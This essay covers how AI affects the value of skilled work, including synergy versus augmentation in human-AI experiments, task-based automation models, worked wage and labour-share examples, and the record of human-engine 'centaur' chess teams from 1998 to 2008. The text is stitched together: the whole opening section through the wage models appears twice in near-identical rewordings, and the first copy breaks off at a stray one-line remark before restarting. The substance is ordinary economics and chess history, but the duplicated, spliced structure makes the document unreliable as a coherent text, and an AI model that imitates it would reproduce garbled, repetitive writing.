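# Skilled work and advanced AI: what chess and later cases show about jobs

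## What it means for skill to complement a machine

Economists use the term "human capital" for the skill, knowledge and experience that make a person's work more productive. People spend time and money acquiring it through schooling, training and practice, and can usually charge more for their work as a result. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it less certain that this investment will pay off, because AI systems now do much of the work that people used to spend years learning.

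In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. For some years afterwards, a person working with a chess program seemed to play better than either did alone, but the programs kept improving, and eventually the person stopped adding anything. Like chess players before them, other skilled workers now face the question of whether they still contribute something once a machine is better at the task.

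Some people think that those who invest in skill and good tools gain the most from AI, while others think that AI will eliminate all jobs. These views conflict about the long run but not necessarily about the present, since machines can make a skill more valuable for years before it loses its value.

In economics, a complement is an input that makes another input more valuable, while a substitute can do another input's work, so having more of it reduces the need for the other. AI complements a skill if more or better AI raises what that skill is worth. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) gives a builder's laser level as an example of a complement, because it helps a contractor frame a squarer house but is of little use to someone who cannot build one. Translation software is closer to a substitute, and employment of professional translators in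 the United States has declined modestly as the software has improved.

### Person alone, AI alone, and the two together

Much of the evidence on people working with AI comes from experiments, and these can establish two rather different things. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the same person without it. Synergy means that a person with AI does better than the person alone and also better than the AI alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, write the difference as two formulas. If P(H) is the person's score, P(A) the AI's score and P(H+A) the team's score, then

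augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A).

Augmentation compares the team with people alone, while synergy compares it with whichever is better alone, the people or the AI. Calculating synergy therefore requires all three scores, and it can be negative even when augmentation is positive. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%, so augmentation was 14 percentage points and synergy was minus 4. Anyone who measured only the people and the teams would have reported a large success, although letting the AI decide was the most accurate option. When the task was to classify images of birds, people alone were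 right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%, so the team was more accurate than either alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the same arrangement helped in one case and hurt in the other because people who are better than the machine overall are also better at judging when to overrule it. People who are worse than the machine don't know which of its answers to reject, so they reject some of the right ones. The experiment didn't test this explanation. If it is correct, skilled workers would lose the ability to supervise a machine at about the same time as it overtook them.

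Most studies cannot show synergy because they never measure the AI by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes (standardised differences in performance between two conditions of an experiment), and only 171 of them came with a score for the AI alone. Leaving out that score is sometimes reasonable. If the law requires a doctor to sign the diagnosis, the sensible comparison is with the doctor working without AI. If the outcome is how much a student has learned, an AI alone cannot be scored. Even so, an employer cannot learn from such studies whether the person was needed.

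Even a proper finding of synergy is weaker evidence about jobs than it might seem. Researchers on human-AI interaction often call synergy "complementarity", which invites confusion with the economists' term. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that the usual measure gives only a yes or a no, and ignores the size of the team's advantage and the resources needed to get it. A team passes the test even if it beats the machine by only a tenth of a percentage point after an hour of a specialist's time. Whether anyone would pay for that hour depends on prices as well as accuracy.

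### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is one unit of work, such as reading a scan or reconciling an account. A job is the set of tasks one person does. A machine can therefore take over a task without taking over the job, and how this affects the worker's pay depends on which tasks are left.

Expertise earns a high wage only if somebody needs it and few people have it. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both jobs protect lives by directing traffic, but in the United States crossing guards earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. This is mainly because almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs years of study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

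A machine can end that scarcity without replacing the worker. Suppose, as the same three economists do, that an airline buys an AI system that talks an untrained person through aircraft maintenance. The airline still needs people to do the work, but they no longer have to be certified mechanics, so pay falls even if the airline hires more people. A different system might handle the mechanic's paperwork and suggest tests for a fault, leaving the mechanic to interpret the results. With this system, training still matters, and the mechanic can take on harder repairs. Both systems would produce augmentation in an experiment.

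According to MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, computers took over many of the tasks of American bookkeepers and accounting clerks between 1980 and 2018. Employment in these occupations fell by a third, while real hourly wages rose by nearly 40%. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) explain this sort of pattern by which tasks are automated. When machines take the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do can charge more. Automating the difficult tasks instead opens the job to people with less training, and their arrival tends to lower the wage.

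This matters for reading statistics on exposure, which measure how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. In their 2024 lecture *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, Autor and Thompson complained that newspapers and economists treat exposure as if it meant job loss. Bookkeepers were about as exposed to computers as anyone, and the ones who kept their jobs did well. A high exposure score is a reason to expect change, but it doesn't by itself show whether pay will rise or fall.

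### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo have built much of the standard theory of automation on this distinction between tasks and jobs. They treat an economy as a long list of tasks, each done by whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. New technology affects workers in three ways. It displaces them from tasks that machines can now do for less. It raises productivity, which makes goods cheaper and increases demand for the tasks people still do. It also creates new tasks, as radiography did for radiologists.

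Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, give a formula for the first two effects in a simple version of the model, where workers displaced from one kind of task do not compete for another:

change in a group's wage = (1/λ) × (growth in output − share of the group's tasks lost to machines).

All changes are in percentages, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. A group that loses no tasks gains from the growth in output. A group that loses many tasks needs a lot of growth to offset the loss, and may not get it. The worst case for workers is a machine only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, because it displaces as many of them as a far more productive machine would but adds almost nothing to output. Economists call this "so-so" automation.

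In the model, automation always lowers the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. It also always raises the average wage. The wage result assumes that markets are competitive, that doubling every input doubles output, and that the supply of capital expands freely at a constant cost.

To measure these effects, Acemoglu and colleagues divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, gender, race and place of birth, and followed the groups from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12% relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wage rose by 8.5% and its hours per person rose by 26%. Because these figures compare groups with each other, they don't show whether automation made workers as a whole richer or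 poorer.

New tasks have been plentiful so far. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18% of workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970. The worry is that AI, unlike earlier machines, may be able to learn the new tasks. The theory does little to address this, because it assumes that every group of workers has some tasks that no machine and no other group can perform. That assumption is convenient for studying the past, but it guarantees that some work remains for everybody, so the theory cannot count as evidence against the view that all jobs will go.

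### When the wage rises and when it falls

It helps to look at an economy small enough to work out by hand. Let L be the number of workers, A the number of machines and Y total output, with

Y = (0.5√L + 0.5√A)².

The formula's elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another in production. Here σ is 2. When σ is above 1, machines take a growing share of income as they get cheaper, and when it is infinite, the two inputs are interchangeable. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which in this economy is 0.5 × √(Y/L).

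With one worker and one machine, output is 1, the wage is 0.5, and the labour share is 50%. If the number of machines rises to 9, output becomes (0.5 + 1.5)² = 4 and the wage doubles to 1. But the labour share falls to 25%, and the income of the machines' owners rises from 0.5 to 3. With 81 machines, the wage would be 2.5 and the labour share 10%. As more machines were added, the wage would keep rising while the labour share shrank towards zero.

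People often confuse a falling labour share with a falling wage, which means workers can buy less. When the labour share falls, owners are gaining faster than workers, but workers may still be able to buy more every year. A falling share still has large consequences for inequality, political power, and a tax system that relies on wages.

Can the wage itself fall? It can, if production also needs something that nobody can make more of. Take land, T, and let machines be perfect substitutes for workers:

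Y = √(T × (L + A)).

With one unit of land, one worker and no machines, output is 1 and the wage is 0.5. Adding three machines doubles output to 2, but the worker and the machines are interchangeable and share the same land, so each adds less than the worker did before, and the wage falls to 0.25. The landowner's income doubles from 0.5 to 1.

| Economy | Machines | Output | Wage | Labour share |
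|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2, nothing fixed | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| σ = 2, nothing fixed | 9 | 4 | 1.00 | 25% |
| Perfect substitutes, fixed land | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Perfect substitutes, fixed land | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 12.5% |

Perfect substitution does not lower wages by itself. If output were L + A, with no land in it, the wage would stay at 1 however many machines arrived. Wages fall when substitution is combined with scarcity. The assumption that capital expands freely matters here because land does not expand. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) reach a more hopeful result under assumptions they consider plausible: average wages rise as long as investment goods, such as machines, get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as the data show they have. So the land example shows what could happen and is not a forecast.

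Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, derives a condition that covers the cases in between. Suppose a third factor is fixed and enters production with exponent α (for land in the example above, α is one half, because of the square root). Write s for the machines' part of the income that workers and machines earn between them. If the number of machines grows by 1%, with the number of workers unchanged, then

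change in the wage = (1 − α)s − (1 − 1/σ)s.

The first term is the productivity effect and the second is displacement. The wage rises only if the first is larger, which happens when σ is below 1/α. The labour share falls whenever σ is above 1, so when σ is between 1 and 1/α, more machines raise the wage but lower the labour share. In the land example, 1/α is 2 and σ is infinite, so the wage had to fall.

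Wabenga Yango sets α at 0.33, which puts the limit at about 3, and σ at 2. With these values, 10% more AI raises output by 1.38% and the wage by 0.35%, and lowers the labour share by about 1% of its former level. The choice of σ is meant to be cautious. Published estimates for capital and labour in general are mostly between 0.4 and 0.7, and even the higher ones that economists have used to explain the falling labour share reach only about 1.3.

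I would not lean on those estimates very hard.

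## What it means for skill to complement a machine

Human capital is the skill, knowledge and experience that make a person's work more productive. People build it through schooling, training and practice, which take time and money, and they can usually charge more for their work as a result. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made that higher pay less certain, because AI systems now do a good deal of the work that people used to spend years learning.

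In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. For some years afterwards, a person working with a chess program seemed to play better than either did alone, but the programs kept improving, and eventually the person added nothing. Other skilled workers now face the question chess players faced before them, which is whether a skilled person still contributes something once the machine is better at the task.

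Some people think those who invest in skill and good tools gain the most from AI, while others think AI will eliminate all jobs. These views conflict about the eventual outcome, but both can fit the present, because machines can raise a skill's value for years before that value disappears.

In economics, a complement is an input that makes another input more valuable, while a substitute can do another input's work and so reduces the need for it. AI complements a skill if more or better AI makes that skill more valuable. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) gives the example of a laser level, which helps a contractor frame a squarer house but is of little use to someone who cannot build one. Translation software is closer to a substitute, and employment of professional translators in the United States has declined modestly as the software has improved.

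### Person alone, AI alone, and the two together

Much of the evidence on people working with AI comes from experiments, and these can establish two rather different things. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the same person without it. Synergy means that a person with AI does better than the person alone and also better than the AI alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, write the difference as two formulas. If P(H) is the person's score, P(A) the AI's score and P(H+A) the team's score, then

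augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A).

A team can show high augmentation but negative synergy, and calculating synergy requires scores for people alone, the AI alone and the team. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment that used the same design, with an equally accurate AI, on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%, so augmentation was 14 percentage points and synergy was minus 4. Anyone who measured only the people and the teams would have reported a large success, even though letting the AI decide would have been more accurate. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the team 90%, which was better than either alone.

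Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the same arrangement helped in one case and hurt in the other because people who are better than the machine overall are also better at judging when to overrule it. People who are worse than the machine don't know which of its answers to reject, so they reject some of the right ones. The experiment did not test this explanation. If it is correct, skilled workers would lose the ability to supervise a machine at about the same time as it overtook them.

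Most studies cannot show synergy, because they never measure the AI by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes (standardised differences in performance between two conditions of an experiment), and only 171 of them came with a score for the AI alone. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to leave it out. If the law requires a doctor to sign the diagnosis, the sensible comparison is the doctor without AI. If the outcome is how much a student has learned, the AI alone has nothing to be scored on. But without that score, an employer cannot tell whether the AI would have done as well alone.

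Even a proper finding of synergy has limited bearing on jobs. Researchers on human-AI interaction often call synergy "complementarity", which is easily confused with the economists' term. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that the usual measure records only whether a team has synergy, and ignores the size of its advantage and the resources needed to achieve it. A team passes the test even if it beats the machine by a tenth of a percentage point after an hour of a specialist's time. Whether anyone would pay for that hour depends on prices as well as accuracy.

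### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is one unit of work, such as reading a scan or reconciling an account. A job is a set of tasks that one person does. A machine can therefore take over a task without taking over the job, and the effect on the worker's pay depends on which tasks remain.

Expertise earns a high wage only if somebody needs it and few people have it. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both jobs involve directing traffic to keep people safe, but in the United States crossing guards earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Controllers earn more mainly because their job takes years of study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship, while almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days.

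A machine can remove that scarcity without replacing the worker. The same three economists imagine an airline buying an AI system that talks an untrained person through aircraft maintenance. The airline still needs people to do the work, but they no longer have to be certified mechanics. It has no reason to keep paying for certification, so pay falls even if it hires more people. A different system might handle the mechanic's paperwork and suggest tests to diagnose a fault, leaving the mechanic to interpret the results. Training still matters here, and the mechanic can take on harder repairs, though an experiment would show augmentation with either system.

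Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over many of the tasks of American bookkeepers and accounting clerks, according to MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Employment in these occupations fell by a third, while real hourly wages rose by nearly 40%. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) explain this sort of pattern by which tasks are automated. When machines take the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder, so less expert workers drop out and those who stay can charge more. Automating the difficult tasks opens the job to people with less training, and their arrival tends to lower the wage.

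Exposure statistics measure how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. A high score is a reason to expect change, but the score alone doesn't show whether pay will rise or fall. Autor and Thompson (2024), in *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, observed that newspapers and economists alike treat exposure as if it meant job loss. Bookkeepers were highly exposed to computers, and pay in the occupation rose even though many of the jobs disappeared.

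### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo have built much of the modern theory of automation on this distinction between tasks and jobs. In their approach, an economy consists of many tasks, each done by whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. New technology affects workers in three ways. It displaces them from tasks that machines can now do for less. It raises productivity, which makes goods cheaper and increases demand for the tasks that people still do. And it creates new tasks, as radiography created the work that radiologists do.

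Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, give a formula for the first two effects in a simple version of the model, where workers who lose one kind of task do not compete for another:

change in a group's wage = (1/λ) × (growth in output − share of the group's tasks lost to machines).

All the changes are in percentages, and λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. A group of workers that loses no tasks gains from the growth in output. A group that loses many tasks needs a lot of growth to offset the loss, and may not get it. The worst case for workers is a machine only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, because it displaces as many of them as a far more productive machine would but adds almost nothing to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation.

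In the model, automation always lowers the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. It also always raises the average wage. The wage result assumes that markets are competitive, that doubling every input doubles output, and that the supply of capital expands freely at a constant cost.

Acemoglu and colleagues measured the size of these effects by dividing American workers into 500 groups by education, age, gender, race and whether they were born abroad, and following the groups from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12% relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wage rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. These results compare groups with each other, so they don't show whether automation made workers as a whole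 richer or poorer.

New tasks have been plentiful so far. In their paper on pro-worker AI, Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* estimates that 18% of workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs that first appeared after 1970. The worry is that AI, unlike earlier machines, may be able to learn the new tasks. The theory offers little help here, because it assumes that every group of workers has some tasks that no machine and no other group can perform. That assumption is convenient for studying the past, but it guarantees that some work remains for everybody, so the theory cannot count as evidence against the view that all jobs will go.

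### When the wage rises and when it falls

It helps to look at an economy small enough to work out by hand. Let L be the number of workers, A the number of machines and Y total output, with

Y = (0.5√L + 0.5√A)².

The formula's elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another in production. Here σ is 2. When σ is above 1, machines' share of income grows as they get cheaper, and when σ is infinite, the two inputs are interchangeable. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which here is 0.5 × √(Y/L).

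With one worker and one machine, output is 1, the wage is 0.5, and the labour share is 50%. With nine machines, output becomes (0.5 + 1.5)² = 4 and the wage doubles to 1. But the labour share falls to 25%, and the machine owners' income rises from 0.5 to 3. With 81 machines, the wage would be 2.5 and the labour share 10%. As more machines were added, the wage would keep rising indefinitely while the labour share fell towards zero.

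People often confuse a falling labour share with falling wages. A falling labour share means that owners are gaining faster than workers, which has large consequences for inequality and for any tax system that relies on wages. Workers may still be able to buy more every year when the share falls, whereas falling wages mean they can buy less.

Can the wage itself fall? It can, if production also needs something that nobody can make more of. Take land, T, and let machines be perfect substitutes for workers:

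Y = √(T × (L + A)).

With one unit of land, one worker and no machines, output is 1 and the wage is 0.5. Adding three machines, each interchangeable with the worker, doubles output to 2. But the worker and the machines share the same land, so each adds less than the worker did alone, and the wage falls to 0.25. The landowner's income doubles from 0.5 to 1.

| Economy | Machines | Output | Wage | Labour share |
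|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2, nothing fixed | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| σ = 2, nothing fixed | 9 | 4 | 1.00 | 25% |
| Perfect substitutes, fixed land | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Perfect substitutes, fixed land | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 12.5% |

Wages fall in this example because machines are perfect substitutes for workers and land is scarce. If output were L + A, with no land in it, the wage would stay at 1 however many machines arrived. The assumption that capital expands freely therefore matters, since land does not expand. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) reach a more hopeful result. Under assumptions they consider plausible, average wages rise as long as investment goods, such as machines, get cheaper relative to consumer goods, and the data support that condition. So the land example is a warning about what could happen, not a forecast.

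Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, derives a condition that covers the cases in between. Suppose a third factor is fixed and enters production with exponent α (for land in the example above, α is one half, because of the square root). Write s for the machines' part of the income that workers and machines earn between them. If the number of machines grows by 1%, with the number of workers unchanged, then in percentage terms

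change in the wage = (1 − α)s − (1 − 1/σ)s.

The first term is the productivity effect and the second is displacement. The wage rises only if the productivity effect is larger, which happens when σ is below 1/α. The labour share falls whenever σ is above 1. So when σ is between 1 and 1/α, more machines raise the wage but lower the labour share. In the land example, 1/α is 2 and σ is infinite, so the wage had to fall.

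Wabenga Yango sets α at 0.33, which puts the limit at about 3, and takes σ to be 2. With these values, 10% more AI raises output by 1.38% and the wage by 0.35%, and lowers the labour share by about 1% of its former level. He regards 2 as cautious. Most published estimates of σ for capital and labour in general are between 0.4 and 0.7, and the higher ones that economists have used to explain the falling labour share reach only about 1.3.

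However, those estimates deserve limited weight because they describe equipment that firms bought in past decades, and direct estimates for labour and AI are scarce. σ also need not stay constant as machines improve. For example, a chess program that once needed a strong player beside it later chose better moves without one. Data on older machines cannot rule out a collapse in wages across the economy, which in this model would require σ to become very high for nearly all work while something else in production stayed scarce.

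## Chess teams of people and engines, 1998 to 2008

Chess was one of the first kinds of skilled work in which the best machines overtook the best people. Its records are unusually good because every game ends in a result and serious players have ratings. Players call a chess program an engine. They call a team of a person and a machine a centaur, a name first used for people who consult engines during a game.

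### From Deep Blue to León

Kasparov had narrowly beaten IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996. He lost the rematch by 3½ points to 2½, winning the first game, losing the second and sixth, and drawing the other three. The Spectator (1997) objected that six games were too few to show that machines had overtaken people, and for some years the best players could still compete with them. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled drawing two matches in 2003 against programs running on commercially available servers. By 2010, he wrote, a $50 program on a home computer would crush most grandmasters, the holders of the highest title in chess.

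Kasparov had noticed that computers were good at the parts of chess where people were weak, and vice versa, and he wondered how well the two would play as partners. He tested this in 1998 in León, Spain, in a match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had a PC running the engine of his choice, a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess. The engines handled tactics, the short forcing sequences in which one oversight can lose a game, so the players could concentrate on strategy.

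A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without engines. With engines, they drew 3–3. Kasparov said the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Both men may have played better than they would have alone, but the engine substituted for the skill in which Kasparov was further ahead. Ten games are not much evidence, and because no engine played by itself at León, the match could not show whether the grandmasters improved on their computers' play.

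### The 2005 Freestyle tournament

Most later claims about centaurs go back to a tournament on the Playchess internet server in May and June 2005. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored it and the German magazine Computer-Schach und Spiele ran it, hence its name, the PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament. "Freestyle" meant that entrants could get help from anyone or anything. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) lists computers, books, club mates and grandmasters as examples. Entrants could play alone or in teams, and an engine could play without a person.

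Players without a chess title had to start in a qualifier, which drew 48 entrants from 20 countries. The best 11 joined titled players and leading computer teams in a main event with 43 starters. Each side had 60 minutes per game, plus 15 seconds per move. Eight entrants advanced to four-game knockout matches, and the first prize for the event was $10,000.

Many people expected Hydra to win. The PAL Group was developing Hydra, a supercomputer with special chess hardware, and entered two versions. The 16-processor version played without human involvement and came 24th, with 3½ points out of 8. The 32-processor version came 16th with 4 points, but a person intervened in its play, and its developers had installed it only two days before the start and had not fully tested it. Kasparov later wrote that Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Only the 16-processor version's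 result is relevant to that claim, because it played without human involvement, and that result comes from just eight games.

After the quarter-finals, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the most powerful chess player on the planet. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Another, Dieb Fritz, was an engine running on its own. It lost to the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a less powerful computer. In one game, Dieb Fritz let its pawns get stuck on squares that hemmed in its own bishop. Kosyrev traded pieces until the hemmed-in bishop mattered, and won the endgame more than twenty moves later. The annotator thought only a person could have planned so far ahead.

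The game illustrates well what a strong player could add. The count of quarter-finalists is weaker evidence than it looks, because titled players did not have to qualify. They took six of the eight quarter-final places, but up to 32 of the 43 starters in the main event could have been titled players, which is about the same share. Some of those 32 were computer teams, so titled players may have done somewhat better than their share of the field, but the reports do not give enough detail to tell.

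The eighth quarter-finalist was an anonymous entry called ZackS. It had won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main event with 6½ out of 8, each time a point ahead of the field. There were rumours that Kasparov was behind it. In the final, ZackS beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above 2600, by 2½ to 1½. The winners then identified themselves as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen 1398, and some of the grandmasters they had overtaken were rated about 1,000 points higher.

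Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which the gap between two players predicts their results. If the opponent's rating is higher by D points, then

expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

When D is 1,000, the expected score is 0.003, or about three points from a thousand games. Without computers, Cramton and Stephen would have had almost no chance.

### How two amateurs won

The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary PCs, and Cramton thanked his father for the use of a computer.

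They relied mainly on two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they listed candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from the moves the engines agreed on. Each then explored different lines. When one found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' assessments.

They also knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain kinds of position, and Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the Playchess server. The pair tried to exploit the horizon effect. An engine of that period searched a limited number of moves ahead and could miss something important just beyond that limit, which a person could find by pushing the analysis further down a promising line.

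Preparation decided the third game of the final, the only one that was not drawn. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of engine games and had found a sharp idea for the sixteenth move in an old correspondence game. When he played it, his team had more time on its clock than at the start, while Dobrov had used several minutes. At move 23, nearly all the engines rated a quiet pawn move highest. The amateurs moved their queen instead, because they thought it would force Dobrov to put his own on a bad square. In the quarter-final, they had learned whom they were playing only minutes beforehand. Without preparation, they nearly lost the second game.

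Kasparov drew a general lesson from the tournament: "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He found it more remarkable that the amateurs had also beaten strong players who had machines but a worse process. In *AI Should Augment Human Intelligence, Not Replace It*, De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) applied the lesson to companies and advised managers to work on how people and AI systems cooperate.

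The "process" included the thousands of hours Cramton and Stephen had spent becoming experts on engines and openings. They were weak at chess by a grandmaster's standards, but this expertise was also human capital, though chess ratings do not measure it. The correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel wrote in *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2006) that they had tried again and again to repeat their success but could not. A better method should have kept winning until rivals copied it, so either the rivals learned quickly or luck had played a part in 2005.

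### Did the teams beat the engines?

*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) states as historical fact that centaurs outperformed the best people and the best machines between 2005 and 2008. Nobody ran a tournament that properly tested this, which would have required entering the same engine both alone and with a person, on the same hardware and with the same time.

Results were mixed in the later tournaments of the eight-event PAL/CSS series. An engine playing alone won the main stage of the fourth event, in 2006, ahead of 75 other entries. In 2007 a 32-processor machine, also playing alone, won the main stage of another event in a field of 112 (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007), but it came only sixth of ten in the final. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won that final with his wife Iweta, an international master (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS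 Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

Nickel thought that lone engines struggled in finals because their opponents came well prepared. He also described an endgame from 2006 in which Black could win by giving up a pawn. Spectators saw the idea, but the engines did not, and White, who was running Rybka, allowed it. The team playing Black was short of time and shuffled its pieces for more than ten moves before it found the idea.

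Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, looked at the quality of the moves instead of the results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to judge games from all eight events and from competitions between engines. He used three measures:

- **Move matching** is the percentage of moves that agree with Stockfish's first choice.
- **Average error** is how much worse the chosen moves are than Stockfish's choice, in units of roughly one pawn.
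- **Scaled error** adjusts the average error for how one-sided the position is, since players give away more when one side is already ahead.

Regan compared 850 performances by freestyle entrants with 849 by engines from the same years. If the two groups were equally good, each should have taken about half of the top places. On move matching, freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two error measures, they took slightly fewer than half of the top places.

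A player can match Stockfish's moves more often than another player and still have a larger average error. Suppose a team matches Stockfish on 65 moves out of 100, loses 0.05 of a pawn on each of 34 others and loses 3 pawns on the last one. Its average error is 0.047 of a pawn per move. An engine that matches only 55 moves but never loses more than 0.05 of a pawn has an average error of at most about 0.023, roughly half the team's. Regan's figures do not show whether such blunders explain his result.

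Regan's own explanation is that half of the engine games came from long matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines, and these had much lower errors than games from other computer events. The CEGT engines also had more time, with two hours for the first 40 moves, whereas freestyle entrants had between 60 and 90 minutes for a whole game plus a few seconds per move. The error comparison is therefore biased against the teams. The move-matching comparison may be biased in their favor, because a team that picks moves on which several engines agree will probably agree with Stockfish too. Regan had worried about a related bias in an earlier version of the study, which used Rybka to evaluate the moves even though many teams had played with it.

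Taken together, the results fit a modest advantage for the teams, or possibly none. They do not support Kasparov's description of the combination as "overwhelming".

*Modeling the Centaur* also describes a more controlled experiment with simulated people. The researchers paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human moves, with Leela, a much stronger engine that had learned by playing itself. A third program chose which partner's move to play. The team had a high potential for synergy, meaning the weaker player's move was sometimes the better one. To benefit, a real player would have to recognize those cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that people lose this ability once a machine is better than they are.

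### Which skill still mattered

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) examined what distinguished good centaurs from bad ones by following 112 players across three kinds of tournament. In conventional chess, people played without help. In centaur chess, they could consult an engine at any time. In engine chess, people selected an engine, adjusted its settings and prepared its databases, but the engine chose every move. Because the same people played in more than one format, the study could test whether the skill that helped them win in one also helped them win in another.

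| Format | Games in the main analysis | Games drawn | Average moves by each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4,929 | 39% | 40 |
| Centaur | 905 | 54% | 50 |
| Engine | 122 | 77% | 70 |

In conventional games, a rating about 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by roughly 22 percentage points and cut the chance of losing by roughly 16. That advantage almost disappeared in centaur games, where players could use engines. A higher rating no longer made a win more likely and only slightly reduced the chance of losing. This matches the León result on a larger scale, with the engine supplying the skill that the weaker player lacked.

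The strength of a player's engine made no detectable difference either, presumably because everyone could get a good one. Several of the best were free, and the professional versions of others cost about $60. A player's record in earlier tournaments with engines did predict results. A player whose record was better by one standard deviation, a typical gap between players, was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. This skill had no clear link to chess rating. Krakowski and colleagues found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners, and 10 of them had studied computing or data science. Only six had an official chess rating, averaging 1,994, which is below expert level.

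Using past results to predict future ones is a little circular, so the researchers also counted how many different engines each player had used before. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. In 2005 the average rating in centaur games was 2,462, close to the 2,487 in conventional games, so strong players were not staying away at first. The centaur average had fallen to 1,928 by 2014, but the main findings also held for 2005 to 2008 alone.

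So the useful skill changed from playing chess to working with engines. The study does not show that people who knew no chess could have done as well, because everyone in it belonged to the international chess federation and the average rating was a little above 1,800. It also cannot show that teams were better than engines alone, because teams played other teams and engines played other engines. The rise in draws shows that opponents had become more evenly matched, which could happen whether or not the humans contributed.

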